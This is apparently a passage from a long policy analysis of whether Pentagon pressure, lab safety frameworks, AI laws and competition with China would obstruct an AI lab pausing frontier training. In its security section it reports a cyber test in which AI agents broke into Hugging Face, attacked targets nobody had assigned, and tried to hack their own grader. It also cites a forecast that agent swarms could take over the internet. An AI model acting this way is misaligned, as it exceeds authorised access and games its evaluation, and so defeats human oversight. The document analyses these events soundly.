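Anthropic's business grew quickly despite all this. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reports that its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it first filed for its share sale. The third-quarter revenue in its later prospectus works out at about $68 billion a year, nearly five times the February rate. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors knew about the exclusion when they bought the shares.

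According to the article, Anthropic also says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. No court has confirmed that figure, but the company could have missed that much business and still grown rapidly.

The revenue figures show that a leading lab can prosper while excluded from defence work. But Lin suspended the wider boycott within a month, so the figures don't show that a lab could survive the punishment Hegseth announced. She gave little weight to Anthropic's later finances for that reason. The figures also come from a year of exceptional demand for AI, and a smaller lab, or one with flat sales, might have had much more trouble reassuring its customers.

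Excluding a lab from defence work weakens the argument that dependence prevents a pause, because a lab that has already lost the Pentagon's business has little more to fear from it as a customer. Anthropic could stop training tomorrow without putting a defence contract at risk. It still faces some pressure, since it sells to civilian agencies and the National Security Agency has been using its Mythos model. It may also hope to win back the defence work, and a reputation for stopping wouldn't help.

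The threat matters more to the labs that still have defence work. Lin thought the government had meant to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably to warn other AI companies and defence contractors. Google, OpenAI and xAI could see from the case how much non-defence business a lab can put at risk by refusing the Pentagon.

But excluding one of them would be an awkward way to punish a training pause. The military would lose a working model because its maker was late with the next one, and would have only two of the usual four frontier labs left as suppliers. The Pentagon has less disruptive options, such as giving the pausing lab fewer orders or leaving it out of the next contract, and neither requires calling the lab a supply-chain risk.

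## Do safety frameworks and AI laws exempt national security from a pause?

A lab would have less to fear from the Pentagon if its own rules or unwritten practices let defence work continue during a pause. A lab can create this kind of national-security exemption in four ways. It can write an explicit exception for government work into its safety framework. It can promise to pause only while no rival is close behind, so that news of Chinese progress ends the pause. It can avoid mentioning government customers in the framework and decide later whether the rules cover them. Or it can withhold a model from the public but supply it to government agencies, so the restriction barely affects them.

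### What each lab has promised

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* with the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025. Labs often revise these frameworks, so each row includes a date.

| Lab and date of text | What triggers a halt | Who decides | Government-only models | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
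| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model able to automate AI research, but only in certain competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | No separate rule | Promised delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability stops deployment until safeguards are adequate; "Critical" also requires safeguards during development | Management, advised by an internal safety group | No separate rule | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones |
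| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A "critical capability level" stops release until a safety review is passed | Internal governance bodies | No separate rule | Its measures may depend on what other developers do |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High" risk stops release; "critical" risk stops development | Senior leaders | Judges risk in the planned setting | Counts only dangers the model would "uniquely" enable |
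| xAI, August 2025 | Test limits before release; possible temporary shutdown in an emergency | Company staff responsible for each risk | Agencies could get abilities that the public doesn't | Access can vary by user |

None of the five safety frameworks explicitly exempts defence or intelligence agencies from a pause. xAI's comes closest, since it suggests that the full abilities of a future Grok model could be available only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies.

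The labs' usage policies, which are separate rules on what customers may do with a model, do contain explicit exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, and Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies despite a general ban on military uses. These exceptions allow particular uses but don't let either company skip a safeguard that its safety framework requires.

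Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, meaning one that people couldn't already cause with existing tools. This test can weaken Meta's promise to stop, even though it doesn't mention defence, because Meta has less reason to stop if a rival releases an equally dangerous model first.

Company insiders make the decision in all five cases. At OpenAI, the internal group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Defence customers don't vote on these decisions, but an executive who wants to please one could still decide in its favour, and nobody outside the company could veto that.

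In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No replacement was publicly known at the start of December.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, qualified its headline pledge with an emergency exception that came close to an explicit national-security exemption. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

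The condition was so strict that a military's desire for a better model to plan a raid would not have met it. The clause also let governments give input on the decision but not make it.

The October 2024 version had a broader exception in a footnote, which didn't require an emergency or any consultation with governments. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then acknowledge the level of total risk and press the US government to regulate.

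That version also eased the rules for trusted users. According to Anthropic's changelog, the safeguards on a general release still had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, but access controls and monitoring were enough for "sufficiently trusted users", who could presumably include a vetted agency.

Even so, the pledge not to train without adequate safeguards lasted until 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) added an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The latest known version, from July, commits Anthropic to delay in two situations.

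In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

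Neither promise applies in the ordinary case, where several labs are closely matched and some have weak safeguards. Both also apply only to models that cross a high threshold. Either the model can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold.

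Anthropic's promise to delay would therefore not cover a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, though the company plans to keep strong safeguards on such models. In April, Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause in any circumstances. But that freedom is less useful than a promise when a powerful customer such as the Pentagon objects, because an executive who isn't bound by a rule has to defend the decision and can't say that the company has no choice.

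### Did the Pentagon influence the rewrite?

Anthropic explains the change as a response to competition. If one developer pauses while others continue, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic presents the change as a break with a policy that ignored what rivals did. This slightly overstates the difference, because the 2024 footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards for much the same reason.

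There is no public evidence that a defence customer asked Anthropic to rewrite its safety policy. Hegseth's ultimatum came on the day the new policy took effect, too late to explain such extensive changes. Earlier pressure is possible, but two days after loosening its pause commitment, Anthropic still refused to drop its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it had been changing its rules to please the Pentagon, it would more likely have dropped the terms the Pentagon objected to.

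The current policy also suggests that defence work gets no special treatment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, must review major contracts for consistency with it, and nothing excludes defence contracts from that review. Anthropic may not need a military exemption now that it has loosened the promise for everyone, but that isn't evidence that it loosened the promise for the military's sake.

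Nobody outside the company knows which drafts its executives considered, but on what is public, competition explains the rewrite well enough without the Pentagon.

### When a rival's progress ends the pause

A promise to pause that depends on competitors' progress can work as a national-security exemption if the competitor is Chinese. Suppose Anthropic is ahead and has stopped work on a highly capable model. If an intelligence agency then warned it that a Chinese lab was three months behind, Anthropic could conclude that its lead was no longer significant and resume work without breaking its policy.

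The government could discourage a pause without threats, by warning Anthropic about secret Chinese projects. Intelligence agencies probably know more about these projects than Anthropic does, and the company could not easily check what they told it. The warning might also be true, in which case a lab that ignored it would be basing its pause on a false belief about how far ahead it was.

Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wants the industry to slow down despite the threat from China, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that threat limits how long he would be willing to stop alone.

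In April 2025, OpenAI added its own clause about rivals, which lets it adjust its safeguards if they release high-risk AI. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links the change to growing pressure to release models quickly. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

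The two companies' clauses would work differently in a race with China. OpenAI's depends on another developer releasing a system, so a secret Chinese military model would not obviously count. Anthropic's depends on what the company believes about its lead, and a secret model could change that belief. OpenAI must also tell the public when it uses its clause. Anthropic must explain its reasoning about competitors in its periodic risk reports, but it may redact information for legal reasons, including national security restrictions.

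Anthropic has one internal check on this. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must both approve the risk report. Their members might ask harder questions about an intelligence warning than an executive who also deals with the Pentagon, but they might lack the security clearances to see the evidence.

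### Government models in the gaps

If a framework has no separate rule for government customers, its general rules presumably cover them. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Supplying a model to an agency is deployment, so the commitment should apply. For a model that reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans", so it would be hard to argue that a model built only for the military is exempt.

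OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) This requirement would cover a run for a defence customer, but OpenAI describes these as early guidelines and is still working on a framework to formalise them.

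Anthropic's reporting rules leave more of a gap. Its risk reports must cover all publicly deployed models and the more dangerous models it uses internally. Read literally, this excludes a model supplied only to government agencies. Such a model is a realistic possibility because Anthropic has had a separate series for national security customers, Claude Gov, since June 2025, as Fudan University notes.

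Anthropic could reply that a government version shares most of its training with a public model whose risks it has already analysed. That is a fair answer if the differences are small, but a weaker one if the government version refuses fewer requests, because refusals are one of the safeguards the analysis relies on. A one-line change extending the reports to every model supplied outside the company would cover government versions too, with a classified annex if necessary.

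One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies and later perhaps in government. If so, a model on a classified network may eventually need stricter checks than a public chatbot.

### Withholding a model from everyone except agencies

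Restricted release is the exemption that labs have most clearly used. The main case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model without intending to release it to the public. Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing, which had 11 founding partners, according to Just Security. The NSA also got access.

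Anthropic's framework probably didn't require it to withhold the model. The July version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none specifically for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore chose to withhold the model and to decide who could be trusted with it, and it broke no promise by supplying an agency.

The company went further in June with Mythos 5. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that it was a version of the public model, Fable 5, without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, for a small number of trusted organisations. These organisations get a more dangerous product than the public does because the company relies on vetting them instead of restricting the model.

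OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The rating required stronger safeguards but did not prohibit release.

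Less is known about who received Astra's restricted cyber features. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, which Just Security compares to Glasswing because it also aims to give defenders a head start. No public account establishes which defence or intelligence agencies, if any, have Astra's full cyber abilities. Astra shows that OpenAI is willing to restrict a capability to certain users, but it is weaker evidence than Mythos that agencies keep access when the public doesn't.

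The federal government has tried to make early access routine. An executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), developers could then give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the access is for review rather than operational use. Still, if a lab takes part and then decides to withhold the model, the government will already have seen what the model can do.

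A model can leak even if the lab gives access to only a few organisations, because each one brings staff, contractors and systems that the lab doesn't control. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors.

This form of exemption doesn't cover a training pause, and it also depends on what the lab is restricting. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the "general release" of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one of them (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A pause in general release could still allow access for selected agencies. But Anthropic would have trouble explaining why a military command should use a model freely if its own staff can't.

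### What the laws exempt

The EU AI Act has the clearest exclusion. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private companies as well as armed forces.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption considerably. A lab that sells the same general-purpose model to European businesses still has to assess and reduce the model's serious risks, whoever else uses it. The European Commission can ultimately order a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Such an order could leave defence users unaffected, because a separate military version could stay in service and the order would not apply to an American command using the model on its own networks.

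California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. If a framework includes a promise to delay, California can in principle enforce it.

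The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had this contract exception.

California's requirement yields to a contract only when the two strictly conflict. Suppose a lab's framework forbids it to deploy a model before it has certain safeguards, and a Pentagon contract requires delivery by 1 March. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, the lab can't satisfy both, so California's requirement would yield. If the contract instead lets the Pentagon use any model the lab chooses to offer, the lab can satisfy both by waiting, so there is no strict conflict. Most of the contract terms that are public resemble the second case.

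The same clause would have mattered more in SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A conflicting contract could have set aside those duties. Under SB 53, such a contract mostly sets aside a lab's duty to follow its own framework. The lab can change that framework without the state's permission, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

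New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after lawmakers agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's disclosure approach. It is less clear whether the New York law, or Illinois' SB 315, gives way to a federal contract as California's does.

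A defence supplier may have some protection even without such a clause. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that state law could not make a contractor liable for a design the government had approved in reasonable detail, provided the product matched the design and the contractor had warned the government of dangers it knew about. A lab might try to extend that reasoning to a state's AI law. But *Boyle* concerned lawsuits over injuries, and a duty to publish and follow a safety plan interferes much less with what the government buys. Because the protection depends on warning the government, a lab also has a reason to tell the Pentagon about a model's dangers in writing.

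Labs can also keep their strictest promises out of the documents enforceable under state law. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and addresses additional legal requirements in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. This separation is reasonable because laws differ and change. But a promise to pause that appears only in the voluntary document may be harder for a state to enforce, though California also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

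None of these laws makes the lab's defence business the deciding factor in whether it may stop training. The exclusions free defence work from some safety duties, but they don't require the lab to keep developing models.

### Should defence work be exempt?

The best argument for an exemption is that attackers will get comparable tools anyway. If a lab discovers that its model can break into a hospital's network, a government that tests its own networks with the model might fix the flaws before criminals find them. When the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June, researchers quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) warned that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up similar tools. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, added that no fix could remove the dangerous ability without making the model less useful to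 defenders.

This is a strong case for giving some defenders access to a finished model, but a weaker one for giving the military everything. The NSA finds flaws in foreign networks as well as its own, and may prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it than report it to the company that could fix it. An exemption meant for defence could therefore leave hospitals exposed for longer. The government can answer that spying on hostile states is also defence, but that needs a separate argument.

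A second argument is that agencies are safer users than the public. The Pentagon vets its staff, records what they do and keeps classified systems off the internet, which addresses most of the worry about misuse by strangers.

The objection to exempting national security is that the exemption would cover the uses where mistakes would do the most harm. A fault that might make a model send a bad email in an office might make it help select the wrong building in a targeting system. Vetting users doesn't help if the fault is in the model. Secrecy also makes such faults harder to find, since outside researchers can't test the system and the lab may not see how the military uses it.

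Defence officials can reply that the military has its own testing and legal review, and that commanders remain responsible for what they order. These are real safeguards that most commercial customers lack, but they were designed for weapons whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance. A lab that has paused because it doesn't understand why its model is misbehaving can't reliably tell a commander when the model will misbehave again.

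The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that the current limits on release are excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. If only a few large companies and agencies have the best defensive tools, everyone else depends on them for protection. On this view, access should be wider, and a special exemption for the government would make the imbalance worse. Wider access also gives attackers more chances to get the model, so the choice between restricted and wider release depends on whether defenders can patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

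Whether an exemption is justified depends on why the lab paused. If it fears misuse by the public, it can let a few agencies use the model for defensive work until a set date, with an outsider who has a security clearance checking how they use it. If it fears theft, a secure government facility may protect the model better than the lab does. If it fears the model itself is dangerous, agencies should wait like everyone else, except to run isolated tests to find out what is wrong.

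## Would the government object to a pause, or want one?

An agency that has to wait for a model may complain, but the president and his cabinet decide how strongly the government resists a pause. In 2026 they rejected calls to slow AI development but also made two labs hold back finished models.

### What officials have objected to

The government's bluntest objections came in September, after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within two days. Within three days, President Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Trump also said in Ireland that "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, "Nothing else would matter". On 26 September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three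 days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that unnamed people inside the administration had already answered calls for a slowdown by asking "What about China?" They feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months.

These speakers all objected to slowing down the whole country, and none of them discussed a single lab delaying a single model. A president could oppose a national slowdown without minding one lab's delay, since other American labs would keep going.

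When officials have objected to one lab stopping, they have mostly objected to losing a tool that an agency already has. Michael was alarmed by that prospect after the Venezuela raid, and the former official had the same worry in August when he said that shutting down Mythos at the NSA would be "unilateral disarmament". The closest thing to an objection to a training pause on the public record is Hegseth's complaint in January about old models, but he was telling officials what to buy.

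So the president's remarks support the third step of the argument, that the government would object to a pause, only if a pause by one lab would shrink the national lead.

### When one lab's halt would shrink the lead

The national lead is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. If the leading American lab pauses, that lead shrinks only until the second-place American lab catches up. The time lost is therefore the length of the pause or the time by which the second lab trailed, whichever is shorter. A lab that isn't in front can pause without reducing the lead, as long as another American lab stays ahead.

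The table starts from a six-month lead and assumes that every lab that hasn't stopped, including the Chinese ones, keeps advancing at the same pace.

| Who stops | Lead after a six-week halt | Lead after a six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US lab, with a US rival one month behind | 5 months | 5 months |
| The leading US lab, with its nearest US rival four months behind | 4.5 months | 2 months |
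| Every US lab | 4.5 months | None |

The leading American labs change places often, so the first row is probably the usual case. In that case, an official who cared only about the national lead would have little reason to object to one lab's pause, even a long one.

The second row applies when one lab has something the others lack, as Anthropic seemed to with Mythos in April. The third row applies if the top labs stop together. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto says he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and the others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, a pause by both companies at once would be close to a national pause.

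A lead in general ability can also differ from a lead in the skill an agency wants. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The test included 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of them, while the most capable closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) achieved it on about 20. Kimi K3 also completed an attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

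The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't have got the same results. There is also no reliable way to convert the scores into months of lead, and Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing. Still, in July the United States seems to have had a comfortable lead in the skill that the NSA most wanted from Mythos.

### If every American lab slowed down

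The last row of the table probably overstates the loss, because it assumes Chinese labs would move just as fast with no new American models to learn from. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and they adopt methods American labs have shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans so closely.

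The larger figure rests on an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks the Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation.

Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling is worth just over three months. If every American lab gave up half its computing power while China did not, the lead would eventually shrink by about three months. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would remove a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. An official who values a six-month lead might still be unwilling to give up half of it.

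Holding back finished models could weaken the American position less than pausing development. If American labs kept their models private for an extra six months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less material to copy, and the two countries' relative positions might hardly change. This depends on Chinese labs still being able to distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs. Anthropic claims its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, a release delay would prevent less copying.

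In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage at ten times the computing power, or one to two years, and judged the burden of safety rules too small to matter. That may be true of rules on testing, but a halt would set a lab back much more than a test, and the measured gap between American and Chinese models is now well under a year. The essay also predicts that China will do best at applications, such as building AI into factories and weapons. If so, the Pentagon could fall further behind by using its models badly than by receiving the next one late.

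The administration has other ways to protect the lead. Amodei asked it to stop selling advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling and prevent distillation. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Trump has instead been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and his administration has held back from sanctioning Chinese firms found to have distilled American models. It has to consider that China could cut off the rare earths American missiles and drones need. An administration willing to risk some of its lead for trade can hardly treat every lost month as intolerable. It could fairly answer that a trade deal gets something from Beijing in return, while a pause by Americans alone would not.

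Labs have also made the China argument themselves. Anthropic has published a case that democracies, rather than authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, so an official who disliked one of its pauses could cite that argument in objecting to it.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised by The New Indian Express, treats the problem as a race between two players. Whether each one pauses depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of the technology, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. Both may pause, or both may race. They may also both prefer to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the other speeds up to overtake it.

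The last case is the one that worries American officials. In the model, it ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, and cutting off the laggard's chips doesn't end it. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins assumes the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for an agreement. If the claim is wrong, a pause is less dangerous than he thinks.

### The security case for stopping

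An unsafe model can endanger the agencies that use it. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. If agents at the NSA behaved like that, they might break into a foreign network the agency had decided to leave alone, exposing an operation or starting a diplomatic crisis.

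Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet. This is a forecast by an executive who wants the industry to slow down, and nobody has shown that it would happen. But the military also relies on the internet, so if the danger is even roughly as he describes, defence officials have their own reasons to want the labs to fix the problem first.

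Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the incident differently. They think the models followed people's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and they blame the failure on poor isolation and the decision to disable safeguards. In their view, any organisation can practise containment on its own systems.

A Pentagon official could take this as a reason to isolate the models better and carry on. That is a good answer for a model that summarizes reports on a closed network, but it is less convincing for an agent used to break into other people's networks, because the agency can't isolate that agent and still use it.

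CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Someone who believes that will want the United States to have the most powerful models and will want a say in who else gets them.

### When the government did the stopping

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* traces this to a phone call in which Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, apparently told the administration that his company had found ways around the model's safeguards. The Commerce Department then sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the model. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including some of the engineers who built the technology. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones,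 so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Fable 5 had stronger safeguards but was going to the public, and it stayed offline for a few more days.

The same day, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. At first, only about 20 customers approved by the administration could use it. OpenAI said the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold and that this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. Fortune (2026) reports that officials had found capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. In this case, the government wanted more restraint than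 the lab's safety framework required.

In May Trump scrapped a stricter draft of the executive order, which would have required a 90-day review, after his adviser David Sacks and others persuaded him that it would help Chinese competitors. The order he signed in early June made reviews voluntary and limited them to 30 days before release. A compulsory six-month halt for the whole industry would presumably meet the same objection.

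By August the administration was less hands-off. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the administration called in executives from the largest labs and told them the government would review new models. Officials wanted to be sure that nobody could use the models to make biological weapons, or to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, whose code users can customise, and many of those are Chinese. An American lab could therefore face a delay that its Chinese rivals avoid.

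Critics attacked both the reasons for these interventions and the way officials made them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that for an administration that wants to beat China, the restrictions were "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company, with no law or process.

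The administration nevertheless accepted a loss of access to some of the country's best models for the sake of security. But in each case it restricted finished models, and no public account describes it telling a lab to stop training. A lab that withheld a dangerous hacking model would probably find allies in Washington, but there is no comparable sign of support for one that stopped work on its next model.

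### Why the labs want the state involved

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads the letter as a request to prepare ways of coordinating later, which is more accurate than some news reports that the signatories had called for the country to slow down.

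They wanted the government's help because no lab can easily stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that industry leaders increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, but that no lab can bear the consequences of slowing down by itself.

The letter says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of frontier AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to slow down, and could set this up quickly. Both claims can be true because supervising a few companies at home is much easier than checking what a Chinese lab is doing.

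Amodei's September essay has more detailed proposals. He is careful to say that pacing doesn't mean halting training. It means that labs take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, and he wants the government's help with each:

1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
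2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors who make such agreements may break antitrust law, so they would need a waiver.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei suggests four levels of agreement with China, which start with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and end with a full pause.

He thinks regulating all US frontier labs is the most effective method because it also covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. If a law made every lab slow down, no lab would have to defy the Pentagon alone, and officials couldn't punish one by giving its work to a faster rival. But Congress could exempt defence work from such a law, as the EU did in its AI Act.

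The main suspicion is that the big labs would benefit. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would burden start-ups more than companies like Anthropic. It also questions whether evaluators would be independent, since Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. These are good reasons for the government to choose and pay the evaluators itself, but the labs would still find it hard to stop alone.

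It would also be hard to check that labs comply. Amodei models his speed limit on nuclear arms treaties, but The New Indian Express points out that those treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the labs could tell the difference, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs haven't kept their promise to give them full employee-like access.

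Some state politicians want a slowdown sooner. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). They have no authority over the Pentagon, but their support would help a pausing lab argue that it wasn't defying the public.

### The White House Accord and the talks with China

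On 29 September, two weeks after calling fear of AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says the accord included steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

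These measures check how carefully a lab works but don't limit how fast it goes. They might still help a lab that wanted to pause. If the White House had encouraged the lab to hire an auditor and that auditor found a serious fault, officials would have more trouble dismissing the pause as a political gesture.

Four days before the Accord, after Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November.

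It is hard to tell how much China wants from these talks. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the New York Times that Beijing appeared more interested in discussing AI than nuclear arms or missile defence. The state-run Global Times, however, attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt to curb China's development and keep the most advanced AI under American control. Neither the incident channel nor the dialogue obliges anyone to slow down. But if reports of American accidents made Chinese leaders more worried about their own models, they would be less likely to race ahead during an American pause.

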